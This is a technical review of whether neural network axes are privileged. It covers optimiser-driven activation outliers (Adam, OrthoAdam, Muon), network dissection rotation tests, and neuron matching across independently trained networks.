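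Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, ran the experiment that Elhage and colleagues had not. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches of text. To SGD they added momentum, a running average of past gradients that does not depend on the axes. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed around zero throughout training with SGD. The SGD model eventually reached the same loss but needed about 16 times as many steps, which is why they used such a small model.

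SGD behaves the same under any rotation of the residual stream, so it does not push features away from the axes. Random starting weights are very unlikely to produce features that line up with the axes.

SGD trains so differently from Adam that this comparison alone can't show which part of Adam matters. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the axes with an optimiser they call OrthoAdam. It multiplies the gradients by a fixed random rotation, applies Adam, and rotates the resulting step back. This keeps Adam's adaptive step sizes but calculates them along axes unrelated to the model's own. They compared OrthoAdam with other optimisers in a 130-million-parameter model based on GPT-2.

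| Optimiser | Average kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, which divides by typical gradient size but has no momentum | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others, but OrthoAdam needed no extra steps and almost matched Adam's perplexity, so slower training cannot explain its low kurtosis. This is the best evidence that the choice of axes inside Adam matters.

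Normalisation gains can also favour the axes during training. The models in the table used a single gain for all coordinates. When Kaul and colleagues gave each coordinate its own gain, the kurtosis under OrthoAdam rose to 380.9. Each of these gains is a separate weight that stretches or shrinks one coordinate during training, and no single weight does the same for a mixture of coordinates. The gains don't restrict the rotations of the finished model, because the next weight matrix can absorb them without changing the function.

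#### Outliers at the first token

The models in the table also used a modified softmax. The ordinary softmax turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1, but the modified version lets them add up to less than 1, so a head can attend to nothing. With the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam's average kurtosis was 323.0.

Much of this came from the first token. In longer training runs with the ordinary softmax, switching from Adam to OrthoAdam reduced the average kurtosis of later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but the first token's only from 514.9 to 446.4. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) distinguishes "massive activations", which appear at only a few tokens, from outliers like those Dettmers and colleagues found, which occupy the same coordinates at all tokens. It is unclear what aligns the remaining first-token values with the axes when neither the gains nor Adam's own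 axes can do so.

Massive activations often accompany attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little information. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), large MLP weights in early layers produce very high neuron activations, which create outliers in the residual stream that draw attention to their tokens. But sinks can occur without these outliers. In a toy-task experiment in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, replacing Adam with SGD removed the massive activations but not the sinks.

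### Muon, Shampoo and SOAP

SGD is too slow for most language models, but some newer optimisers avoid fixed axes and still train quickly. Muon averages recent gradients of a weight matrix into a matrix M and writes M as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ is diagonal. It then replaces the nonzero entries of Σ with 1, which gives the step UVᵀ. If we rotate the residual stream by R, then for a matrix that writes to the stream, M becomes RUΣVᵀ and the step becomes RUVᵀ. This is the original step rotated by R, so Muon favours no axes. Shampoo multiplies the gradient by matrices calculated from past gradients, and SOAP runs Adam along axes derived from those matrices. The matrices and axes rotate with the stream.

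Muon is now used to pretrain large language models, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). But developers usually still train the embeddings and the output layer with AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay, so part of the training still depends on Adam's coordinate axes.

This exception is important. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each.

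| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and two changes to the architecture | 0.04 |

One change used a single normalisation gain for all coordinates. The other added a pair of learned matrices, one after the embeddings and one before the output layer, which can spread outliers from the embeddings across many coordinates. With only one of these changes, the excess kurtosis was 66.69 or 703.23, depending on which was kept. The full method also kept it near zero in a one-trillion-token run. Attention sinks persisted in that model too, even though it didn't have the outliers.

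Replacing Adam with Muon in most of the network was therefore far from enough. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that the optimiser's effect needs to be separated from the architecture's. The only Adam model in Park and colleagues' comparison had the standard architecture, so the result does not show how much the two architectural changes would have achieved without Muon.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, varied both the normalisation and the optimiser. They calculated the typical size of each coordinate over many inputs, then took the kurtosis of these sizes without subtracting their mean. This measure is 1 when all coordinates are equally large, so the usual Gaussian benchmark of 3 doesn't apply. In a 125-million-parameter model with standard normalisation, it was 61.4 with AdamW and 5.1 with SOAP. Increasing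 Adam's ε, which makes the steps depend less on each weight's past gradients, reduced the AdamW value to 43.6.

Changing the architecture also helped, even without a new optimiser. He and colleagues removed the normalisation layers, scaled down each block's contribution to the stream, and limited the attention scores by another method. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW, the peak value stayed below 10, whereas it exceeded 600 in the standard model. Combining the new architecture with SOAP in the smaller model gave a peak of 1.2.

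They also found that the layers with the largest outliers tended to be those where different inputs had nearly parallel activation vectors. Vectors can be parallel in any basis, but a few coordinates become large only if the shared direction lies near their axes. This suggests that the architecture and the task help create a dominant direction, while a per-weight optimiser like Adam helps align it with an axis. In their experiments, the relation between parallel vectors and outliers did depend on whether the optimiser worked weight by weight.

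#### Results that do not fit

In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimisers and measured the ratio between a vector's largest and median coordinates. Muon gave the lowest ratios, as expected, but Shampoo gave the highest, above AdamW. The models followed the OLMo 2 design, which normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream. Unequal gains in this normalisation make the architecture favour the stream's axes, which may partly explain the results. Higher learning rates also increased the ratio for every optimiser, and the best rate differed between optimisers.

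In the same study, Vlassis and colleagues rounded models' weights and activations to 4 bits and found that large outliers did not predict how much accuracy a model lost. Among 1.5-billion-parameter models with the same loss before rounding, accuracy afterwards was 63.9% for models trained with Shampoo, 62.5% for AdamW and 47.8% for Muon. The size of the outliers in one layer does not measure how rounding errors accumulate across layers. Good performance after rounding is therefore not reliable evidence that a model has no favoured axes.

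Results outside ordinary language-model pretraining are also mixed. *S2D* (2026) reports that vision encoders develop large outliers with both AdamW and Muon, and that these grow with longer pretraining. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports that fine-tuned language models had slightly lower kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four benchmarks, and slightly higher kurtosis on another.

### A large coordinate need not be a meaningful one

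Outlier coordinates seem to be useful to the model, since zeroing them does damage. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examined such coordinates in the last layer of many language models and found that they generally raise the scores of common words. When the context calls for a rarer word, the other coordinates together can outweigh them. Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier coordinates are an artefact of the optimiser with no meaningful feature behind them, because the same coordinates are large whatever the input, but a value can be useful even if it hardly changes between inputs.

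But a direction can serve this function without having a coordinate to itself. The rotations that Ashkboos and colleagues use to prepare models for rounding remove the outliers without changing the outputs. A direction that favours common words still does so after the rotation, but its effect is spread over thousands of coordinates, so zeroing one would do little damage. The original ablation shows that the direction matters and that training placed it near an axis, but not that it has to be there for the model to work.

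High kurtosis is also weak evidence about most of the coordinates. In the earlier example, a single large value raised the kurtosis to 560, while the other 1,279 coordinates were random numbers. Rotating those coordinates among themselves would leave the kurtosis almost unchanged. So a few outliers in a stream are no reason to expect each remaining coordinate to represent a concept. Some stream axes recur across language models, but that does not show what they represent either.

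A direction can also matter to the model's behaviour without lying near any axis. Guda (2026) takes the output vector of the token that a model predicts, removes that direction from the stream, and finds the few remaining directions along which prompts differ most. Scrambling these directions during generation changed the text after about one token on average, compared with about 23 tokens for 12 random directions. The method does not use the stream's coordinates, so it would find the equivalent directions in a rotated copy of the model. Guda asks whether such directions should also count as privileged. Unlike Adam's axes, which are special because of how the model's weights were stored during training, these directions are special because of how the model uses them.

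## Are neurons easier to interpret than random directions?

An architecture or an optimiser can favour a layer's axes without giving any of them a meaning that people can name. Researchers can test whether neurons have such meanings more often than other directions do by applying the same test to both. A random direction, like a neuron, gives one number per input, so any test that needs only that number works on either. Published comparisons disagree, partly because they use different tests.

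### Top images and labelled regions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy et al. (2013) picked out the few images that gave a neuron its highest values, from a set the network had not trained on, and then did the same for random directions. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, while those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They saw the same pattern in AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs. They concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer.

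Their evidence was a set of example images that they judged by eye. They acknowledged that the top images show little about how a neuron or direction responds to other inputs.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced this judgement with a score. It introduced Broden, a collection of images labelled with more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. Network dissection scores a convolutional channel by comparing its activation map for each image with that image's labels.

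1. Record the channel's activation at every position in every image, and find the value that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the area above that value.
3. For each concept, add up the area that is both marked and labelled, and divide it by the area that is either marked or labelled.
4. If the channel's highest score is above 0.04, count it as a detector for that concept.

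For example, suppose the marked area is 100,000 pixels, dogs cover 300,000 pixels, and the two overlap by 20,000. Together they cover 380,000 pixels, so the score is about 0.053 and the channel counts as a dog detector, even though four fifths of the marked area is not dog. The cut-off is lenient, though Bau and colleagues report that changing it alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

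They also asked people to check the labels. Among the channels people could interpret in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, so the method is more reliable for objects than for simple patterns.

#### Rotating the channels

Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of that last convolutional layer, in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and by less when they rotated the layer only part of the way. If most directions matched a concept, the rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many.

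The journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects, and the count fell in both. It also found that for some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a random mixture of channels looked consistent, but the mixture matched the concept less well over the whole dataset than the best single channel did. A few top images can therefore make a direction look more coherent than it is, which helps explain the disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues.

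The rotation did not remove information that the network needed. Retraining the layers after an AlexNet's frozen convolutional layers raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one. Rotating a layer before its ReLU did lasting damage in the experiments described earlier, but here the rotation came after the ReLU, so the next weight matrix could undo it. Two bases for a layer can therefore be equally useful to the rest of the network even when one matches far more concepts.

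Bau and colleagues' result is better evidence than the earlier comparison by eye, because they scored every direction by the same rule over a whole dataset. But a channel that detects something missing from Broden's list of concepts does not count as interpretable. Some random directions also passed the test, so finding a concept that matches one neuron is not enough to show that the neuron's axis is special.

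### What happens without the ReLU

AlexNet uses ReLU, which makes the neuron axes special. Godfrey and colleagues asked whether neurons lose their advantage when no activation function acts on the layer. They applied network dissection to the block outputs of a standard ResNet-50 and of the modified ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt described earlier, which both have no ReLU after the residual addition. As they rotated each layer, they measured the fraction of channels that counted as detectors.

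| Where they measured | Effect of rotation on the fraction of detectors | Are single channels privileged? |
|---|---|---|
| Block output, standard ResNet-50 | Falls | Yes, by the ReLU |
| Block output, ResNet-50 without the final ReLU | Stays about the same | No |
| Block output, ConvNeXt | Rises | To some extent, by the depthwise convolutions |
| Inside a residual block, ResNet-50 | Tends to rise | Yes, in the standard version |

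The results for the two ResNet-50 block outputs are what we would expect if the ReLU gave neurons their advantage. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Godfrey and colleagues used existing weights for the standard network but trained the modified one themselves, using SGD with momentum. This optimiser does not favour the axes of a residual stream, so the modified network's flat result also fits the choice of optimiser.

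However, the networks without the final ReLU had far fewer detectors in any basis, so there were fewer for a rotation to eliminate. Their random directions were still less interpretable than the neurons of a standard ResNet.

The increase in ConvNeXt is harder to explain. If nothing favoured the axes, rotation should have made no difference on average, and the depthwise convolutions should, if anything, have favoured single channels. Rotation may have produced many detectors for the same concept. For example, if one channel responds to sky with much larger values than any other channel has, a rotation adds a positive share of that response to about half of the new coordinates, and many of them might then count as sky detectors. This would raise the fraction of detectors without adding any new concepts.

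The results from inside the residual blocks are the hardest to reconcile with an explanation based on symmetry. Godfrey and colleagues report the increase for the modified ResNet-50 in their main text, but describe it for both versions in their appendix. In a standard ResNet-50, a ReLU follows every convolution, either directly or after the addition, so the architecture privileges the channel axes throughout the block. Yet rotated directions tended to match concepts more often than the channels did. In the modified version, the last convolution in a block has no ReLU after it, so whether the channel axes are privileged depends on the convolution.

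These results weaken the paper's suggestion that ReLU's symmetries justify focusing on single neurons. The results for block outputs support this suggestion, but those for the inner layers show that neurons on privileged axes do not always match concepts more often than random directions do.

### Symmetry or sparsity?

Removing a ReLU allows the network to compensate for rotations, but it also stops the layer from producing zeros. With a ReLU, a typical input activates only some of the layer's neurons, and the rest output zero. Rotation mixes the neurons and destroys this sparsity, which could by itself explain why rotation reduces the number of detectors.

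Suppose a layer has 256 neurons, each of which detects one concept. Each concept covers a random 5% of the image area, and its neuron has a value of about 10 there and 0 everywhere else. The 0.5% of positions where a neuron's value is highest all lie within that 5%, so its score is 0.5/5, or 0.1, well above the cut-off of 0.04.

A random direction gives each neuron a positive or negative weight of about 1/16. At any position, about 13 neurons are active, and their weighted sum varies with a standard deviation of about 2.2. A single concept typically changes this sum by only 0.6. Even a positive change only doubles the chance that a position is in the top 0.5%, and the score is about 0.01. The concept with the largest weight typically scores about 0.03, which is still too low.

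Rotation would therefore remove most of the detectors in this layer, and the calculation does not depend on which matrices can pass through ReLU. Without a ReLU, each channel may already be a dense mixture of concepts, so rotation would only replace one mixture with another. That would explain the flat result for the modified ResNet-50. The calculation assumes that each neuron already detects one concept, so it explains why rotation removes detectors but not why training produces them.

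Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, suggest how ReLU's zeros might make training more likely to produce interpretable neurons. With three ReLU neurons, some inputs give only the first neuron a positive value. ReLU sets the other two to zero, so the first neuron alone has to represent all the differences between those inputs. In one layer of an image classifier, they found that neurons that tended to be active at the same time as the others scored lower on an automatic measure of interpretability. This fits the sparsity explanation, although it is only a correlation.

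#### The LeakyReLU test

LeakyReLU could distinguish between the two explanations. It has the same intertwiner group as ReLU, but it multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. If the group is responsible, rotation should reduce the number of detectors at any slope between 0 and 1. If the zeros are responsible, the reduction should shrink as the slope increases. A slope of 0.01 would be a poor test because the negative values would still be almost zero.

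Godfrey and colleagues did train LeakyReLU networks with various slopes, but they used them for stitching, not dissection. When they allowed only reordering and positive scaling of channels between the stitched halves, accuracy fell by a similar amount at every slope they tried below 1. At a slope of 1, LeakyReLU is the identity. This result fits their calculation of the group, but it does not show whether single channels match concepts.

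#### Softplus and tanh

Another way to separate the explanations is to compare two activation functions that both privilege the neuron axes but produce different kinds of activations. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) does this with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Some of the networks use tanh and others use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that is close to zero for large negative inputs.

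Each network learned 11 simple tasks. One was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. Saha and colleagues looked for two groups of neurons, one supporting each of these two tasks. They set each group to zero in turn and calculated a score that is high if this harms the group's own task and spares the other. They then repeated the test with groups of directions, which they found by learning a change of coordinates.

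| What each group consists of | Score with softplus | Score with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, grouped by how much each task makes them vary | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by a learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a learned invertible matrix | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, a search over all ways of assigning neurons to groups found no useful grouping, and the best score was only 0.08. But the learned rotation did find partly separate directions for the tasks. The symmetry groups cannot explain the difference between softplus and tanh, because neither allows rotations. Near-zero activations can explain it, since softplus produces them for all large negative inputs and tanh does not.

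This is good evidence that privileged axes are not enough to make neurons specialise. It is weaker evidence for sparsity in particular, because tanh, unlike softplus, also has an upper limit and treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically. The test also concerns tasks rather than visual concepts, and it uses learned rotations rather than random ones.

### Moving the privileged axes

Bird's *The Spotlight Resonance Method* changes the axes along which an activation function acts, rather than removing the function. It uses autoencoders, which compress an image into a small layer and then reconstruct it. To test whether activations cluster around a chosen set of directions, its method rotates a cone through the plane spanned by two of them and counts the activation vectors inside the cone at each angle. If the activations do cluster this way, the count peaks whenever the cone points along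 one of the chosen directions.

In one example, a 24-neuron layer represented handwritten digits, and tanh acted along 24 rotated axes instead of the neurons' own. The cone included vectors within about 26 degrees of its centre. Before training, few vectors fell inside it at any angle. After training, clear peaks appeared along the rotated axes, and in some planes about 90% of all images fell inside the cone at the peak. In a similar network with ten neurons, Bird also swept the cone through planes spanned by the neuron axes and by random directions, and found no regular peaks in either case.

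If the activation function is simply rotated, any clusters must move with its axes. A network that uses the rotated function Rσ(R⁻¹x) is equivalent to an ordinary tanh network whose neighbouring weight matrices have absorbed the two rotations. Bird used random Gaussian starting weights and gradient descent with momentum, neither of which favours any axes, so training the rotated network is the same as training an ordinary one in different coordinates. The more informative result is that activations cluster around the function's axes at all.

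#### Removing the axes altogether

*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* tests this by comparing ordinary tanh with an isotropic version, which treats all directions alike. The two functions give the same outputs for inputs along a neuron axis and differ elsewhere. Bird trained autoencoders with an 18-neuron layer to reconstruct small colour photographs, then counted how often an activation vector lay close to a plane spanned by two neuron axes.

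Early in training, the count was about 2,000 for both functions. It stayed near that level with isotropic tanh but typically rose to about 200,000 with ordinary tanh. In the plots, the ordinary networks' activations collected in narrow beams, while the isotropic networks' activations were spread more smoothly. Some deeper isotropic networks also developed clusters, but these did not line up with the neuron axes.

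Bird found a similar contrast between ordinary and isotropic versions of LeakyReLU. These experiments come closest to separating symmetry from sparsity, because LeakyReLU doesn't produce ReLU's zeros. The measured layer also had no activation function before it, so the function could affect this layer only through training. Activations can therefore cluster around particular directions without zeros. But the experiments tested clustering in small autoencoders and did not count concept detectors.

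#### Clusters and concepts

Clusters do not always form along the axes. In some of the tanh networks, the beams lay halfway between axes, where two neurons are equally active. Bird also tested an activation function with evenly spaced special directions, one more than the number of neurons. Activations gathered near these directions in larger networks, but as far as possible from them in small ones. An activation function can therefore influence a layer's structure in ways that single neurons describe poorly.

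A cluster along an axis may also reveal little about what the images show. If 90% of the images lie near one axis, being near it doesn't distinguish most of them from one another. Bird looked for meanings by comparing the image categories on either side of selected axes. One axis had strongly negative values for ships and aeroplanes and positive values for frogs and horses, which Bird interpreted as a contrast between sky or water and woodland. Another seemed to separate vehicles from pets. Bird picked these examples by hand, and some other axes showed no such differences. The examples therefore show that interpretable axes can occur in these networks, but not how often they do.

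### Directions chosen to be interpretable

Even if neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, other directions could be easier still. Klindt and colleagues looked for such directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50 that classifies small photographs. They used K-means to group images with similar activations and took the centre of each group as a direction. They then scored the interpretability of every neuron and every new direction by how similar its top five images are to one another.

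They calculated the similarity with another neural network that approximates human perception. They checked it against an earlier experiment in which people looked at a neuron's top images and chose which of two new images would also activate it. The automatic choices agreed reasonably well with people's choices in early layers but less well in later ones, so they chose an early layer.

The K-means directions scored higher than the layer's 256 neurons, and higher than directions from a sparse autoencoder and several older methods. This shows that a search can find directions that score better than neurons. It does not contradict Bau and colleagues' finding that random directions match fewer concepts than neurons do, because Klindt and colleagues did not compare the neurons with random directions.

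The score uses only the top images, a weakness it shares with the comparison by Szegedy and colleagues. K-means also starts from images with similar activations, which gives it an advantage on a test that rewards similar images. Klindt and colleagues found that the K-means directions scored higher than neurons even in untrained networks, so part of the advantage must come from the images and the architecture rather than from training.

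They also tried the simplest kind of mixture, adding the activations of two neurons. Most sums scored lower than the better of the two neurons, but this alone doesn't show that mixing makes neurons harder to interpret. If the three scores were random draws from the same distribution, the sum would score highest only a third of the time, so most sums would score below the better neuron even if mixtures were just as interpretable as neurons. A substantial number of sums did score higher than both neurons, and the neurons that were already the most interpretable had the least to gain.

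Learned directions can also separate functions that share the same neurons in language models. Saha and colleagues trained a change of coordinates on sentences that shared either meaning or grammatical structure but used different words. One group of the new coordinates mainly captured meaning and another mainly captured structure, although individual neurons contributed to both.

This does not show whether the neurons are better than random directions, because the method searches for the best coordinates instead of drawing them at random. De Varda and colleagues provide a random comparison for linguistic features by applying random rotations to language models. Saha and colleagues also generally used the output of a model's second-to-last layer, averaged over all the words. In a standard transformer, this output normally comes from the residual stream, so nothing in the architecture would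 make the two functions line up with single coordinates.

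## Do independently trained networks arrive at the same neurons?

Tests that compare neurons with concepts depend on which concepts are listed. A researcher can avoid using labels by training two networks on the same task from different random starting weights and checking whether the neurons of one reappear in the other. If they do, something other than the starting weights must have produced them, such as the task, the architecture or the training algorithm.

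A match between two neurons still has to be compared with a baseline, because a neuron that follows the overall brightness of an image will correlate with many neurons in any other network, trained or not. Some researchers compare trained networks with untrained ones, which shows what training adds. Others compare a network's neurons with rotated axes of the same network, which shows whether the neurons match better than other directions do. The two baselines can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of networks.

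### How to match neurons

Because of permutation symmetry, neuron 7 of one network has no particular relation to neuron 7 of another. Researchers usually run both networks on the same inputs and calculate the correlation between every neuron of one and every neuron of the other. Suppose two networks, A and B, have three neurons each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
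| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

One method is to reorder the neurons so that the total correlation between pairs is as high as possible. Pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives a total of 2.2, or an average of 0.73 per pair. Pairing A1 with B1, which seems natural, gives at most 1.8 because it leaves A2 with a weakly correlated neuron.

Another method pairs each neuron in B with its best match in A, even if that match is already taken. B1 and B2 both get A1, and the average rises to 0.77. This works for layers of different widths, but it is more lenient because one neuron in A can match many in B. With thousands of candidates, some pairs will also correlate well by chance. Researchers can correct for this by choosing the pairs on one set of inputs and measuring their correlation on another.

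These methods go back to *Convergent Learning* (2015), by Li, Yosinski and colleagues. According to *Contravariance Theory*, this work found that separately trained networks can learn individually similar features, but also subspaces that they share and represent along different axes. Later studies have mostly tried to determine how common each is.

### Stitching with reordering and scaling only

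Stitching two networks together tests whether one can use the other's activations, so it measures more than correlation. The researcher freezes both networks and trains only the matrix that connects them. The matrix only needs to reorder and rescale neurons if both networks have the same ones, but it has to mix neurons if the networks encode the same information along different axes.

Godfrey and colleagues tried both kinds of matrix on 32 pairs of small convolutional networks, which classified CIFAR-10 photographs with an average accuracy of 91.3%. They connected the networks in each pair at their ReLU layers and treated channels as neurons. Accuracy barely fell when the matrix could mix channels freely. When it could only reorder channels and multiply them by positive numbers, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at every layer but one.

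So a large part of the difference between two training runs is in the order and scale of their neurons. The neurons also differ in other ways, since the free matrix did better than the restricted one at the same layers. If the two networks had the same neurons, the restricted matrix would have done just as well, unless the search for the best reordering failed. The search could have failed, because there are too many reorderings to try and Godfrey and colleagues searched a continuous approximation of them instead.

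Low-rank matrices, which pass on only a few mixtures of the channels, did much worse than reordering, although even a rank-1 matrix has more adjustable numbers than a set of channel scales. The number of adjustable parameters therefore can't explain why reordering works. But a low-rank matrix also discards most of the layer's information, while reordering keeps it, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the channel axes themselves are shared. A better test of that would be to rotate the first network's activations and then look for the best reordering.

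A direct comparison of activations suggests that independently trained networks match less closely at later layers. On a scale where 1 means identical, a similarity score that allows only reordering and positive scaling of neurons fell from 0.62 at an early layer to 0.44 at a later one. A score that allows any rotation fell from 0.77 to 0.51 between the same layers.

### Wider networks merge better without matching better

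Other evidence for shared neurons comes from merging, in which a researcher averages the weights of two trained networks. The merged network usually performs badly, because each neuron's weights are averaged with those of an unrelated neuron. It can work well if the researcher first reorders one network's neurons to match the other's. In earlier studies of wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, merging after reordering raised the error by less than 2 percentage points. One could conclude that wide networks learn the same neurons in a different order.

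Brown and colleagues tested this conclusion by measuring the correlation between neurons directly. They trained pairs of ResNet20 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 at several widths, up to 32 times the standard one. For each pair, they reordered one network's neurons to maximize their correlation with the other's. Merging did less damage in wider networks, but the correlation between matched neurons stayed almost constant and far below 1.

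Merging must therefore improve for some other reason. Brown and colleagues found that it also improves with width when the neurons aren't reordered. They then averaged a trained network with a random one whose weights had the same overall size, and the loss of accuracy again shrank with width. Wide networks seem to tolerate noise better, and a second network's weights act partly as noise, so a successful merge is poor evidence that two networks share neurons.

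They also found that, at every width except the narrowest, two random, untrained networks matched each other better than two trained networks did. This is probably because the neurons in random layers are all drawn from the same distribution. A near copy of any given neuron is therefore easier to find in a second random layer when the layers are wider, and in an infinitely wide layer every neuron would have one. Training moves neurons away from this distribution, evidently to different places in different runs.

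This is strong evidence against the idea that training leads to one set of neurons, but it does not show that the neuron axes are arbitrary. In the experiment described earlier, Brown and colleagues rotated a layer of a different CIFAR-10 network before its ReLU, and retraining could not repair the damage. Two trained networks could also match less well than random ones and still match better along their neurons than along other axes.

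### Making the neurons repeat

Neurons repeat more reliably if two networks share some of their weights. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze them and trained the remaining blocks from a new random start. Freezing only two blocks made the neurons match much better, both in ConvNeXt networks trained on CIFAR-10 and in vision transformers trained on ImageNet. The frozen blocks match perfectly by construction, which would raise any average that includes them. But connecting the two ConvNeXt networks with no matrix in between also caused fewer errors.

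Residual connections may explain this, because the blocks they join have to share one set of coordinates. Normally these coordinates can differ between training runs. Once the first blocks are frozen, the coordinates of what they add to the running sum are fixed, and later blocks that used rotated coordinates could not read it correctly. The hidden neurons inside the later blocks can still come in any order.

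In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) study a more general way to give neurons fixed roles. They call a neuron identifiable if it represents the same feature in every training run. (The identifiability discussed earlier instead concerns whether a function determines its network's weights.) In their networks, each weight is the sum of a fixed number, shared by all runs, and a trainable number. The trainable part may also have a fixed multiplier, which can be zero.

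For example, suppose two neurons have fixed weights (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the task needs one neuron with weights (11, 0) and another with (0, 11). If the first neuron ends up with (11, 0) and the second with (0, 11), the trainable weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their squares add up to 2. If the neurons swap roles, the trainable weights are (−10, 11) and (11, −10), and the sum is 442. Weight decay therefore strongly favours the first arrangement. Without the fixed weights, the sum would be 242 for both arrangements.

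Bürgin and colleagues prove that when the fixed weights are much larger than the trainable ones, the penalty for swapping two neurons is roughly proportional to the squared distance between their fixed weights, counting only the part of those weights that acts on the layer's actual inputs. In networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, large fixed weights made it nearly optimal to match each neuron with the neuron at the same position in the other network. The digit networks could then be merged without reordering their neurons, and the CIFAR-10 networks could be merged this way to some degree.

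In one version, each neuron had a different set of weights fixed at zero, which formally removed permutation symmetry, but the neurons still took different roles in different runs. Real inputs are redundant, so a neuron with no connection to a pixel can get nearly the same information from neighbouring pixels. The dimension of the data matters for a similar reason. With 64 neurons and large fixed weights, merging two networks without reordering their neurons lowered accuracy by 46.4 percentage points when artificial data varied in two dimensions, and by 6.1 points when it varied in 32.

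A neuron with a fixed role also can't learn much, because it stays close to its fixed weights. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a network in this regime can't learn some functions. Their theory also assumes that ordinary training runs learn essentially the same features and differ mainly in the order of the neurons. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the low correlations that Brown and colleagues found. The experiments with fixed weights don't resolve this conflict, because they show only that a neuron's best match is in the same position, and that match can still be poor.

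### Comparing neurons with rotated axes

The rotation test checks whether a network's own axes match another system better than rotated axes do. The researcher matches the units of the two systems and scores the match, then rotates one system's activations at random and matches and scores them again. Since rotation leaves the geometry unchanged, a drop in the score must come from the choice of axes. A third score, from a rotation trained to maximize the match, shows how much better the match could be on other axes.

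In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) looked for shared axes in several brain systems and in convolutional networks trained on natural sensory inputs. They found that axes agreed between individual brains, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. The last result is especially interesting because brains and artificial networks don't share starting weights or a training algorithm. Khosla and colleagues also report that these axes keep the number of active neurons low and reduce the wiring needed to read them.

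In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Williams and colleagues tested whether the shared axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 image classifiers on CIFAR-10. An additional objective rewarded half of them for matching a reference network's axes at some layer and the other half for avoiding a match. The networks that matched were more accurate whichever layer was tested, and the gap was wider for deeper layers.

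Srivastava and colleagues take this as evidence that activation functions such as ReLU make some axes more useful than others. But their measure of alignment reflects the overall arrangement of the activations as well as the axes. A network that has to avoid aligning with a good reference network may lose useful information altogether, and would then do badly whatever its axes. A fairer control would match the reference network's geometry along rotated axes.

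### The residual streams of language models

The residual stream of a transformer is a harder case, since no activation function acts on its coordinates. De Varda and colleagues applied the rotation test of Khosla and colleagues to 12 language models from six families, including three Mamba models, which are not transformers. They averaged each coordinate over the words of a sentence, leaving out the first token, and the last if it was punctuation or a special token, because the activations there were often so large that they inflated the results.

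They first compared pairs of models on 627 sentences, with the small model Pythia-160M in every pair. They matched each unit in one model with the unit in the other that correlated with it most. The average correlation was 0.27 along the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. Rotation lowered the correlation in all 12 pairs, and it kept falling as the rotation went from partial to complete. Two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random seeds had the highest correlation along their own axes, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

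#### Small but consistent

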